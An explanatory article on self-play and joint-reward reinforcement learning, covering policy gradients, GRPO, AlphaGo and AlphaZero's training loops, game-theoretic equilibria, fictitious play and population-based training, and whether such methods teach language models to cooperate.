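# Self-play and joint-reward training, from AlphaGo to language models

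## Games, rewards and learning by playing oneself

Self-play is a way of training a computer program on games in which the other players are current or earlier copies of the program. It became famous in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sae Dol in Seoul. AlphaGo had first learned from the games of human experts. It then learned from hundreds of thousands of games against itself, according to *From games to biology and beyond* by DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026). In Go, one side's win is the other side's loss. Researchers are now studying whether self-play can also teach language models, the programs behind chatbots, to cooperate.

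Cooperative tasks need a different kind of reward from the one used in Go. Designers usually compute one number from the whole team's result and give it to every member. This number is called a joint reward. Self-play and joint rewards both belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying things and collecting rewards instead of copying correct examples. A single-player game is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

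### One player in a corridor

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the example of a corridor with three cells, L, M and R. At each step a walker chooses left or right. The move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the walker stays where it is. Entering R gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. There are no other rewards.

The walker is the agent, its current cell is the state, and left and right are its actions. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action, usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. The return is the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the game, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor, here 0.9, for every step of delay. Going from L to R in two steps therefore gives a return of 0.9, and one slip on the way reduces it to 0.81.

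A value function gives the agent's expected return from each state if it follows its policy. Under the policy "always go right", a walker in M collects 1 with probability 0.8 and is still in M one step later with probability 0.2. So V(M) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(M), which gives V(M) = 0.976. The same reasoning gives V(L) = 0.857.

If the walker instead chooses its direction by tossing a fair coin at every step, with a wall to stop it at the left end, the value of M drops to 0.743. Its expected return from M is 0.934 if it goes right once and then resumes tossing the coin, and 0.553 if it goes left once and then resumes. The advantage of an action is this expected return minus the value of the state, so at M the advantage is +0.19 for going right and −0.19 for going left.

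Learning consists in making actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Methods that do this directly go by the name of policy gradient. Write θ for the adjustable numbers inside the network, π_θ(a | s) for the probability that the network gives to action a in state s, and J(θ) for the expected return. The direction in which to change θ is then

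∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here E is an average over many games, the sum runs over the steps t of a game, γ is the discount factor and A is the advantage. The last factor is the change to the network that would make the chosen action more probable. Multiplying this change by the advantage makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

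Multiplying by the plain return instead would make going left more probable every time it happened to end well, because no return in the corridor is negative. The walker would still learn to go right in the long run, since the updates for going right are larger on average, but it would need many more games. Subtracting the value of the state removes much of this noise. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) shows that the subtraction doesn't change the average direction of the updates, because the probabilities of all actions add up to one and a quantity that is the same for every action therefore cancels out.

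An advantage is always relative to a particular policy. Once the coin-tosser has learned to go right every time, the advantage at M is zero for going right and −0.18 for going left, because the average value at M is now the value of going right.

### Several players and three kinds of game

With a second walker in the corridor, the state becomes a pair of positions, and what happens next depends on both walkers' moves. This is a Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, and a reward function for each agent. Each agent tries to maximise its own expected return.

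The reward functions determine the kind of game. If the first walker to reach R gets 1 and the other gets −1, the game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain equals the other's loss. If both get 1 as soon as either arrives, the game is common-reward, and their interests coincide. If each gets 1 for its own arrival but the two can block or help each other on the way, the game is mixed-motive, because their interests partly agree and partly conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) divides the field the same way. Murphy and Garrido-Merchán use "general-sum" for games with no restriction on the rewards, which include mixed-motive games.

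According to Garrido-Merchán, one walker can treat the other as part of the corridor only while the other's policy is frozen. The walker that is still learning then faces exactly an ordinary one-player problem. When both learn at once, the same action in the same state leads to different results early and late in training, so the guarantees of one-player theory no longer hold.

The smallest games have a single state, and each player moves once, choosing between two actions, so a two-by-two table can list the rewards for every outcome. The first number in each cell is the reward for the player who picks the row, and the second is the reward for the player who picks the column. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which the row player wins if the two coins match.

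| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

For a common-reward game, imagine two people who cannot talk and who each earn 1 if they walk through the same door.

| | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| **Left door** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right door** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The standard mixed-motive example is the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
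|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. You can find one in a payoff table by checking, cell by cell, whether any agent would gain by switching alone.

In matching pennies, one player would gain by switching in every cell, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium has both players choosing heads and tails with equal probability, for an average reward of zero. A program that can learn only one fixed action per state cannot represent this solution. An opponent can exploit any other mix. For example, a row player who shows heads 60% of the time loses an average of 0.2 per round to an opponent who always shows tails. A policy's exploitability is the average amount a best-responding opponent can win against it.

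The two-door game has the opposite problem, too many equilibria. It is an equilibrium for both players to choose left, and another for both to choose right. If both toss coins, that is also an equilibrium, with an average payoff of 0.5 each, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Since the payoffs for matching are the same at either door, the players need a convention, an arbitrary way of acting that works only if the partner uses it too.

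In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. If each player instead receives a joint reward, the sum of the two individual rewards, then each gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when both defect. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. The designer has replaced a mixed-motive game with a common-reward game, which is fine in training, but nobody can count on players sharing a reward outside it.

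Self-play is easiest to set up in symmetric zero-sum games. Murphy describes how one network can play both sides of a chess game if the two sets of pieces are swapped in the input before the second player moves. The opponent becomes part of the environment, so any one-player learning method, including the policy gradient, applies. But that environment changes with every update because the opponent is the learner itself.

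### A language model as a player

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. This makes it a policy, with the text so far as the state and the text it adds as the action. In a game with several players, one whole turn naturally counts as one move. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), for instance, two players each write a short message and then propose how to divide some coins, and the rules of the game turn the proposals into payoffs. For self-play, the same model plays both roles, with its role specified in the prompt. The designer still has to find a reward. Where an answer is clearly right or wrong, the reward can come from a verifier, a program that automatically checks whether an output is correct and returns 1 if it is and 0 if it is not.

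The policy gradient also needs advantages, and so some estimate of value. Training a second network to supply it has proved unstable for language models, according to Piche and colleagues. Many researchers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a model for mathematics, introduced. GRPO has no value network. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the advantage of answer i comes from comparing its reward rᵢ with the rewards of the whole group:

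Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model answers a sum four times and the verifier scores the answers 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation of these four scores are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. In the basic version, every token gets the advantage of its whole answer, so when sensible working ends in a slip, training makes both the working and the slip less likely. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the full objective, which also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

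Like the value of the state in the corridor, the group mean estimates how well the current policy does, on average, from this prompt. The estimate is crude with four samples, so GRPO tends to run with many more samples per prompt than older methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes. Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of making a rare success count for more than a common one. With scores of 1, 0, 0, 0, the lone correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four answers score the same, right or wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) reports this as a problem on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

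GRPO suits single answers better than long games. Applying it at each move of a game would require playing out several continuations from every position, so the number of games would grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Piche and colleagues avoid this by playing a group of complete games with the same random events, such as the same deals, and comparing the returns from each round onwards across the group. The players may have moved differently in earlier rounds, so the positions being compared may differ, which makes the baseline less precise than it is for several answers to the same arithmetic problem.

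### Four meanings of "transfer"

The claim that self-play "transfers" to language models can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

In the most modest sense, the question is whether language models improve at a game when researchers train them on it by self-play or with a joint reward. Hassabis makes a claim of this sort about the method when he writes that DeepMind's latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, though he does not specify which. His clearest case is AlphaProof, which combines language models with AlphaZero's learning and search to prove formal mathematical statements. AlphaProof is good evidence that parts of the method work beyond board games. It has little to do with cooperation, because proving a statement involves no second player with interests of its own.

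People may also mean that skill carries over to other tasks, for example that a model does better at mathematics after practising a card game against itself. A rising win rate in the game does not show this. The test has to use problems that were absent from training and compare the model with one that received the same amount of training on something else.

In a cooperative game, an agent's score depends on its partner. Two agents who train together on the two doors may settle on the left one and score perfectly, while a pair trained separately may settle on the right. If one agent from each pair then play together, they score nothing, although both scored perfectly in training. Researchers call a test that mixes agents from separate training runs cross-play. This kind of test matters most for language models that will work with unfamiliar people or AI systems.

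The last meaning is the most demanding. An agent that learned to cooperate under a joint reward, when its interests coincided with its partner's, must keep cooperating when it meets someone in a situation like the prisoner's dilemma, where it could gain at the other's expense. It must also avoid being exploited. Common-reward training alone gives no reason to expect either, because the agent had nothing to gain by defecting during training. Further training on individual rewards may also erode the cooperation. Piche and colleagues found that it led several open models to play greedily, even though they were inclined to cooperate at first.

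## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned from their own games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The state is the position, an action is the choice of a point, and the reward, given only at the end, is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The board allows about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, according to Hassabis. A player has roughly 250 moves to choose from at each turn and a game lasts around 150 turns, so no computer can try every continuation.

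Chess programs looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula, written by experts, that counted the pieces and considered things like the safety of the king. Nobody found a formula that worked well in Go. Li (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, names the game's size and the difficulty of judging a position as the two things that made Go so hard for computers. The best programs before AlphaGo judged a position by playing it out to the end many times with largely random moves and counting how often each side won. They reached the level of a strong amateur.

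### AlphaGo's four stages

DeepMind first used supervised learning, with no rewards, to train a neural network to predict human moves. The training data came from 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, an internet Go server. On a million positions kept out of training, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time, a figure that Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, takes from DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature*. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) gives a slightly lower rate, 55.7%, and reports that the human's move was among the network's top five almost 90% of the time. The network could therefore narrow some 250 candidate moves to a handful that usually included the one a strong player would choose.

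The imitation network was a weak player on its own. It won only 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program, when it picked moves from its probabilities without looking ahead.

In the second stage, self-play, DeepMind copied the imitation network and improved the copy with the policy gradient. The copy played against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself, and after each game the update made all the winner's moves more probable and all the loser's moves less probable. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) notes that the baseline was zero in the first round of this training, so the advantage of each move was the final result, +1 or −1. Li explains that drawing opponents from a pool of earlier versions kept the learning stable and stopped the network from fitting too closely to a single opponent.

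This stage took one day and 10,000 updates of 128 games each. The total of 1.28 million games is more than the "hundreds of thousands" in Hassabis's account. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) reports that the resulting network won 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% against Pachi, still without looking ahead. The rise from 11% to 85% is the clearest measure of what self-play added, because both networks had the same architecture and faced the same opponent.

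In the third stage, DeepMind trained a value network, which takes a position and returns a single number estimating who will win. An ideal value function would give the result under perfect play, but nobody knows what perfect play in Go looks like. DeepMind instead trained the value network to estimate the expected result when the self-play network plays both sides. The team had the self-play network play itself and recorded who won.

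Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome, so a network trained on whole games can memorise them instead of learning what makes a position good. DeepMind avoided this by training on 30 million positions, each from a different game, which took 50 graphics processors a week.

The last stage combined the parts in a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead selectively. The search builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. It runs many simulations, each of which starts at the root and chooses moves until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree. The search adds this position, evaluates it and passes the evaluation back to every move along the path. Because Go is zero-sum, the sign of the evaluation flips from one level to the next. When time runs out, the program plays the move at the root that the simulations visited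 most often.

AlphaGo evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played out from that position. A much smaller network chose the moves in these quick games. It correctly predicted human moves only 24% of the time, but it took two microseconds per move, compared with three milliseconds for the large policy network.

The search used the large network's probabilities to choose which moves to look at first. DeepMind used the imitation network for this, even though the self-play network beat it four times out of five. The explanation in the *Nature* paper, which Plaat calls a speculation, is that the imitation network spread its probability over several good moves, while the self-play network concentrated on the one it rated best. A search needs alternatives to compare. In the finished program, self-play therefore contributed through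 the value network, while the network that suggested moves was trained on human games.

DeepMind tested AlphaGo with some of its networks switched off and found that each one made the program stronger. The complete program beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 the following March. Another version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017.

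### One step of the search

At every position in the tree, the search has to decide which move to follow next. It keeps three numbers for each move a. P(a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave to the move. N(a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move so far. Q(a) is the average of the evaluations that those simulations brought back. The search follows the move with the highest score:

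score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has not yet examined much. A move's bonus shrinks as the search visits it and grows slowly as the search visits other moves.

Suppose c = 1 and a position has 100 visits, so the square root of the visit count is 10. Move A has a prior of 0.5, 80 visits and an average of 0.55. Move B has a prior of 0.1, 4 visits and an average of 0.45. The other moves received the remaining 16 visits, and we can assume their scores are lower.

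| | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Move A** | 0.55 | 0.5 × 10 / 81 = 0.06 | 0.61 |
| **Move B** | 0.45 | 0.1 × 10 / 5 = 0.20 | 0.65 |

The search tries B, although A has done better so far, because four visits are too few to rule B out. If B's evaluations stay around 0.45, the search visits it once more after this. After those two visits, B's bonus has dropped to 0.14 and its score to 0.59, so the search returns to A. If the new evaluations are much better than 0.45, B's average rises and the search keeps exploring it. In this way, a good move that the network underrated can overtake one that it overrated.

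A low value of c makes the search stick to the moves that looked best early on. According to Plaat, AlphaGo used c = 5, while earlier Go programs had mostly used values below 0.75.

### AlphaGo Zero's loop

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, used no human games. Its single network took a position s and returned a probability for every move, written p, and a value v between −1 and +1 for the player whose turn it was. AlphaGo Zero also dropped the quick games that AlphaGo's search had played to the end, so its own search evaluated new positions using v alone. The network received only the stones on the board, the recent moves and the colour to play. AlphaGo's networks had also received features that people had designed, such as how many stones a move would capture.

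The network started with random weights, so its first games were random play. From there the program went round the following loop.

1. In the current position, run a search of 1,600 simulations with the latest accepted network. Mix some random noise into the priors at the root, so that the search occasionally looks at moves that the network rates as poor.
2. Turn the visit counts at the root into probabilities π, which are each move's share of the visits. Draw the next move from π. After the first 30 moves of the game, play the most visited move instead.
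3. Continue in this way for both sides until the game ends. The rules determine the winner. Set z = +1 for every position in which the player to move went on to win, and z = −1 for the others.
4. Store the triple (s, π, z) for each position of the game.
5. Draw stored positions at random from the latest 500,000 games, and adjust the network so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z.
6. After every 1,000 training steps, let the new network play the best one so far. If it wins at least 55% of 400 games, use it to generate the games from then on.

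The program played in batches of 25,000 games and reached 4.9 million games in three days, so it completed just under 200 batches.

Step 5 minimises one loss function, which adds up three terms:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · log p(a) + k · ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. No network can bring it to zero, because similar positions sometimes lead to a win and sometimes to a loss. If the player to move won 60 of 100 games that passed through similar positions, the average of z is 0.2, and v = 0.2 gives the smallest average squared error.

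The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from those of the search. Suppose the search from the example had stopped at 100 visits. Then π is 0.80 for move A, 0.04 for move B and 0.16 for all the other moves together, while the network's priors were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The term is then 0.79. It falls to its minimum of 0.60 if the network's probabilities match the search's.

The last term penalises large values of the network's weights θ, and k is a small constant. The penalty discourages the network from memorising individual positions, which large weights would let it do.

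### Why the search can act as a teacher

The network is trained to match the search's move probabilities, π, so it improves only if π is better than the network's own move probabilities, p. The search has no source of Go knowledge apart from the network and the rules, so any improvement must come from how it uses them.

A move can be good in most positions of a certain type but, in one of them, lose ten stones to a capture three moves later. The network has to rate the move in a single pass, and because the position resembles many others, it gives the move a high prior. The search follows the move, plays the capture on its own copy of the board and evaluates the resulting position. With ten stones gone, even a mediocre value function will rate that position as bad. The search passes the low value back up the tree, which lowers the move's average and shifts further visits to other moves. It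 thus corrects the network's initial rating by using the network to evaluate a later position that is easier to judge. Near the end of the game, the search doesn't need the network's evaluation, because the rules give the exact result.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that a neural network makes scattered errors of evaluation, which tend to cancel when the search averages over a large part of the tree. The traditional search in chess programs carries the single largest error up to the root, because it assumes that both sides always play the move with the best evaluation.

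Once the network has learned to give the losing move a low prior, the next search doesn't have to use visits to refute it and can look further ahead. The improved network strengthens the search, which again provides targets that are better than the network's own predictions. Li describes this as policy iteration, a classic reinforcement learning method that alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. Training on the outcomes z evaluates the policy, and the search improves it.

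*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the gains from one round to the next as small, but the teacher, which is the network with search, is far stronger than the network alone. Plaat puts that gap at around 2,000 points on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. At 2,000 points, the weaker side would win roughly one game in 100,000. The search may only shift some probability from one move to another in any one position, as in the example, but a game consists of many positions, and a single bad move can lose it.

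The search also gives much more precise feedback than AlphaGo's policy gradient. In AlphaGo's self-play stage, each game produced one number, and the update applied it to every move, so a blunder in a game that the player won anyway became more probable. It took very many games for such errors to average out. In AlphaGo Zero, each position has its own target π, which assigns a probability to every move and not just the best one, so the network keeps the alternatives that AlphaGo's self-play network had lost.

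The search can still be wrong. If the value function misjudges a whole class of positions in the same way, averaging won't remove the error, and the search will choose moves based on it. Only actual game outcomes can correct the error, and only if such positions come up in training. This is one reason training adds noise at the root of the search and randomizes the choice of moves early in the game. Even so, some errors survived in strong Go programs, and attackers later found them.

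### What learning from scratch achieved

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis report that it beat that version 100–0 after three days, and that after 40 days it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten Ke Jie. During play, AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while the version that beat Lee had used 48 of them across many machines. Generating the training games took far more hardware, around 2,000 of these chips by Li's estimate.

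During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of human opening theory, including joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners. It found simple joseki first and harder ones later, and eventually favored some variations that human players hadn't used.

Plaat attributes the speed of this learning to the order of the examples. In self-play the opponent is always exactly as strong as the learner, so the problems start easy and get harder as the network improves, whereas a beginner who studies the games of masters has to make sense of everything at once. This explanation is plausible, but AlphaGo Zero also had a better network than AlphaGo. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 Elo points, and a newer type of architecture added another 600. The comparison with AlphaGo therefore shows that the program could do without human games, but it doesn't isolate the effect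 of dropping them.

Training a program on data it produces itself can be unstable. The program can get stuck in a cycle or forget how to beat opponents it used to beat, and researchers had reported both problems before. DeepMind saw neither in AlphaGo Zero. Plaat attributes this to the very large number of games, small training steps and plenty of exploration. He adds that other groups found the results hard to reproduce, because DeepMind published the program's many settings but not always the reasons for them. Several groups, including Facebook, still built open-source versions.

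### AlphaZero and two more games

In December 2017, AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board) and Go. Silver and colleagues removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that depended on Go. AlphaGo Zero had turned each training position into eight by rotating and mirroring the board, which works because the rules of Go are the same in every orientation. This isn't possible in chess, where pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero didn't use symmetries in any of the games. Chess also has draws, so z could now be 0 and v became the expected result instead of a probability of winning.

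The team also dropped the gate in step 6. AlphaZero kept one network, updated it continually and always used the latest version to generate games. Each search in training used 800 simulations instead of 1,600. All three games used the same settings, except for the amount of noise at the root, which depended on the typical number of legal moves.

The team trained a separate network for each game, using 5,000 chips to generate self-play games and 64 more to update the network. Each network then played 100 games against a strong opponent at one minute per move. The opponents were the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days in Go.

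| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play games** | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| **Training time** | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| **Overtook** | Stockfish after 4 hours | Elmo in under 2 hours | the Seoul version of AlphaGo after 8 hours |
| **Final match** | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It could win with far fewer positions because its network directed the search to the most promising moves. AlphaZero also found the twelve most common human openings by itself, and it beat Stockfish in matches that started from each of them.

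The hours in the table don't reflect how much computing power the training took. It used 5,000 chips, which few organisations could have supplied. The conditions of the chess match were also not ideal for Stockfish, which had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. Plaat reports that for the version of the paper published a year later, DeepMind gave Stockfish 32 gigabytes and a more usual time limit of three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero still won.

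In Go, AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, though DeepMind had eventually trained AlphaGo Zero about a hundred times longer than AlphaZero. The victory shows that the loop can work without the gate and the symmetries, but not that dropping them made the program stronger, because the amount of hardware and several other things also changed.

The learning method of AlphaZero, which is often cited as a general game player, is general at least across these three games. But training started from random weights for each game, and the chess network can't play Go. In terms of the four meanings of transfer, AlphaZero shows that a method can work on new games, though it provides no evidence that skill from one game helps in another.

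### What the loop relied on

Shortly after the match with Ke Jie, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed the properties of Go that had made AlphaGo possible, and Li reproduces the list. The game has no randomness, both players see the whole board, moves are discrete, a perfect simulator exists, games are short, and the result is quick to determine. Karpathy also listed the large collections of human games, but AlphaGo Zero did not need them five months later. The other properties still held, and the self-play loop relies on several of them.

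The search needs exact rules because it simulates moves that nobody has played, and the program has to work out the position after each one. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules and used it to generate positions, recognise the end of a game and score it. If the rules in the program were slightly wrong, the search would find the moves that exploit the mistake, and the network would learn them. Li mentions healthcare, robotics and self-driving cars as fields where an accurate enough model is hard or impossible to build.

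The loop also requires an enormous number of games that are quick to run. In chess, AlphaZero played about 1,360 per second, and nearly all the early ones were terrible. Bad games do no harm on a simulated board, but a robot that learned the same way would wear out long before it became good, and a program that had to play against people would run out of opponents.

The network learns which positions are good or bad entirely from z, the result of the game, so each game needs a clear winner. In Go, the program can determine the winner by counting the board. In formal mathematics, a computer can similarly check whether each step of a proof is valid, which is one reason AlphaProof could reuse so much of AlphaZero's method. If the score is only a rough measure of what the designer wants, the same training loop will produce a program that is very good at getting a high score but not necessarily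 at the intended task.

The possible moves must fit in a list because the network has one output for each move and the selection rule compares their scores. For Go the list has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing. For chess it has 4,672 and for shogi 11,259, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. These lists are manageable, but if a move were a paragraph of text, no list could contain all the options, and the search would need another way to come up with candidates.

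Finally, the game has exactly two players, with opposite goals. A single number v can therefore describe a position for both of them, because a position worth 0.3 to one is worth −0.3 to the other. Having opposite goals also makes a copy of the program a useful opponent. When the search considers a move, it uses the program's own network to predict the reply. If the real opponent plays something weaker, the program normally benefits, which follows from the minimax theory of zero-sum games. Players have no such protection in a cooperative game like the one with the two doors, where both lose their reward if they follow different conventions.

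## Why self-play suits two-player zero-sum games, and where it still fails

AlphaZero beat Stockfish without having trained against it, and AlphaGo Zero, which trained on no human games, beat opponents that had learned from them. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, explains why self-play can be enough in two-player zero-sum games.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

Take matching pennies again, but suppose that a match on heads pays the row player 2 instead of 1.

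| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 2, −2 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A row player who shows heads 40% of the time averages 0.2 per round whatever the opponent does, because the average is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 against heads and −0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 against tails. The column player can also hold the row player to 0.2 by showing heads 40% of the time. According to the theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a number, called its value. One player has a policy that earns at least the value on average, the other has a policy that concedes no more than the value on average, and these policies form a Nash equilibrium.

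An agent with an equilibrium policy doesn't need to know anything about its opponent. It could announce its probabilities in advance, as long as each individual choice stays secret. But a row player who shows heads 60% of the time loses 0.2 per round to an opponent who always shows tails, as in the original game. When a game's value isn't zero, exploitability is the distance from that value. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) uses the same definition. The exploitability here is 0.4, because the game's value is 0.2 and the row player gets −0.2.

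Equilibria in these games are also interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which one a training run finds. Suppose two runs end in different equilibria, and the first player's policy from one run plays the second player's policy from the other. The first policy earns at least the game's value against any opponent, and the second concedes at most that value, so the result is exactly the value. Neither player can do better by switching policies, so the new pair is also an equilibrium.

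Both properties disappear in the game with the two doors, where two players earn nothing if one follows the left-door equilibrium and the other follows the right-door equilibrium. The same happens in a mixed-motive version in which one player earns 2 at the left door and 1 at the right, and the other earns the reverse. If each plays the equilibrium it prefers, both get zero. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the players can't choose different ones, and defecting guarantees a reward of at least 1, but both players could get 3 by cooperating.

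*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) cites the team behind Meta's program for Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, who argued that self-play without human data no longer guarantees a policy that performs well when the task is to cooperate with humans.

Even in zero-sum games, the guarantee covers only the worst case. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, although paper would win every round. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent trained to capture these missed winnings. It practises against strong opponents, its own past versions and deliberately flawed players, such as overly aggressive ones, and uses the history of the session to adapt to the opponent's mistakes.

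### Going in circles

Self-play may not find a safe policy even when one exists. Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, is the standard example. Suppose version 1 of a program always plays rock, and each new version learns the best response to the one before. Version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, so the win rates would look like perfect progress, yet version 4 is identical to version 1. Every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

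Smaller updates don't necessarily help. If both copies play rock slightly too often, paper has a positive advantage and becomes more likely, which then gives scissors a positive advantage, and so on. In larger games, the same cycling shows up as forgetting. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how an agent may keep improving against its current self while losing the ability to beat an earlier version.

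In fictitious play, an idea from 1951, each new version learns the best response to the average of all past versions instead of the latest one. Suppose again that version 1 plays rock, and that each new version keeps the previous version's move when two moves are equally good. Version 2 plays paper. The average opponent is now half rock and half paper, so version 3 also plays paper, which wins half the games and ties the rest. After one rock and three papers, scissors earns 0.5 on average and paper only 0.25, so version 5 switches to scissors. Six versions in a row play scissors, the next nine play rock and the next twelve play paper.

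| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 109 | 26% | 33% | 41% | 0.08 |
| 1,306 | 31% | 33% | 36% | 0.02 |

The average approaches one third each for rock, paper and scissors, and a theorem guarantees this kind of convergence in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The individual versions never converge, however. Version 1,306 plays scissors every time and would lose every game to rock. One therefore has to deploy the average to benefit from fictitious play, for example by picking a past version at random for each game. Progress is also slow, which is a serious problem when each version takes a day to train, though not when it takes a microsecond to compute.

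AlphaGo trained against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which resembles fictitious play, but AlphaZero always played against its latest network, and DeepMind reported no cycling in AlphaGo Zero. Plain self-play is evidently enough for some games. A recent example is an agent for Generals.io, a strategy game in which players can't see the whole map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with an ordinary policy gradient for seven days on four graphics processors. It led all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public server and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. A moving average of the network's weights over training consistently played better than the latest weights. Like fictitious play, this avoids relying on a single version, though it averages weights rather than policies.

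Plain self-play may succeed because cycles are rare among strong players. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and others that in real games such as Go, the better the players are, the more likely it is that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.

### Training against a population

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) made choosing opponents a separate step of training. Its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a growing collection of policies for each player and repeats the following steps.

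1. Let the policies in the collection play each other, and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which a move is the choice of a policy, and compute a mixture of policies for each player.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture. These opponents are frozen, so this is an ordinary one-player problem.
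4. Add the new policy to the collection.

The weighting rule in step 2 determines the kind of training. If all the weight goes to the newest finished policy, the method cycles like the first rock-paper-scissors program. Equal weights give fictitious play. A third option is to take the weights from the Nash equilibrium of the table. In rock-paper-scissors, a collection that starts with rock then gains paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of these two is to play only paper, and the best response is scissors. Once all three moves are in the table, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no further policy can beat it. The method reaches this equilibrium exactly with three policies, while fictitious play had only approached it after 1,306.

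The method is harder to use in larger games. In the worst case, the collection has to include every possible policy. Each new policy may need a long training run that relearns the basics from scratch, and the payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players. Lanctot and colleagues also point out that a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents never sees the parts of the game that those opponents avoid, so it may play badly there. They therefore give every policy in the collection at least a small probability of being chosen as an opponent. They also developed a version that needs less computation because it trains a fixed number of policies in parallel and doesn't need the full table.

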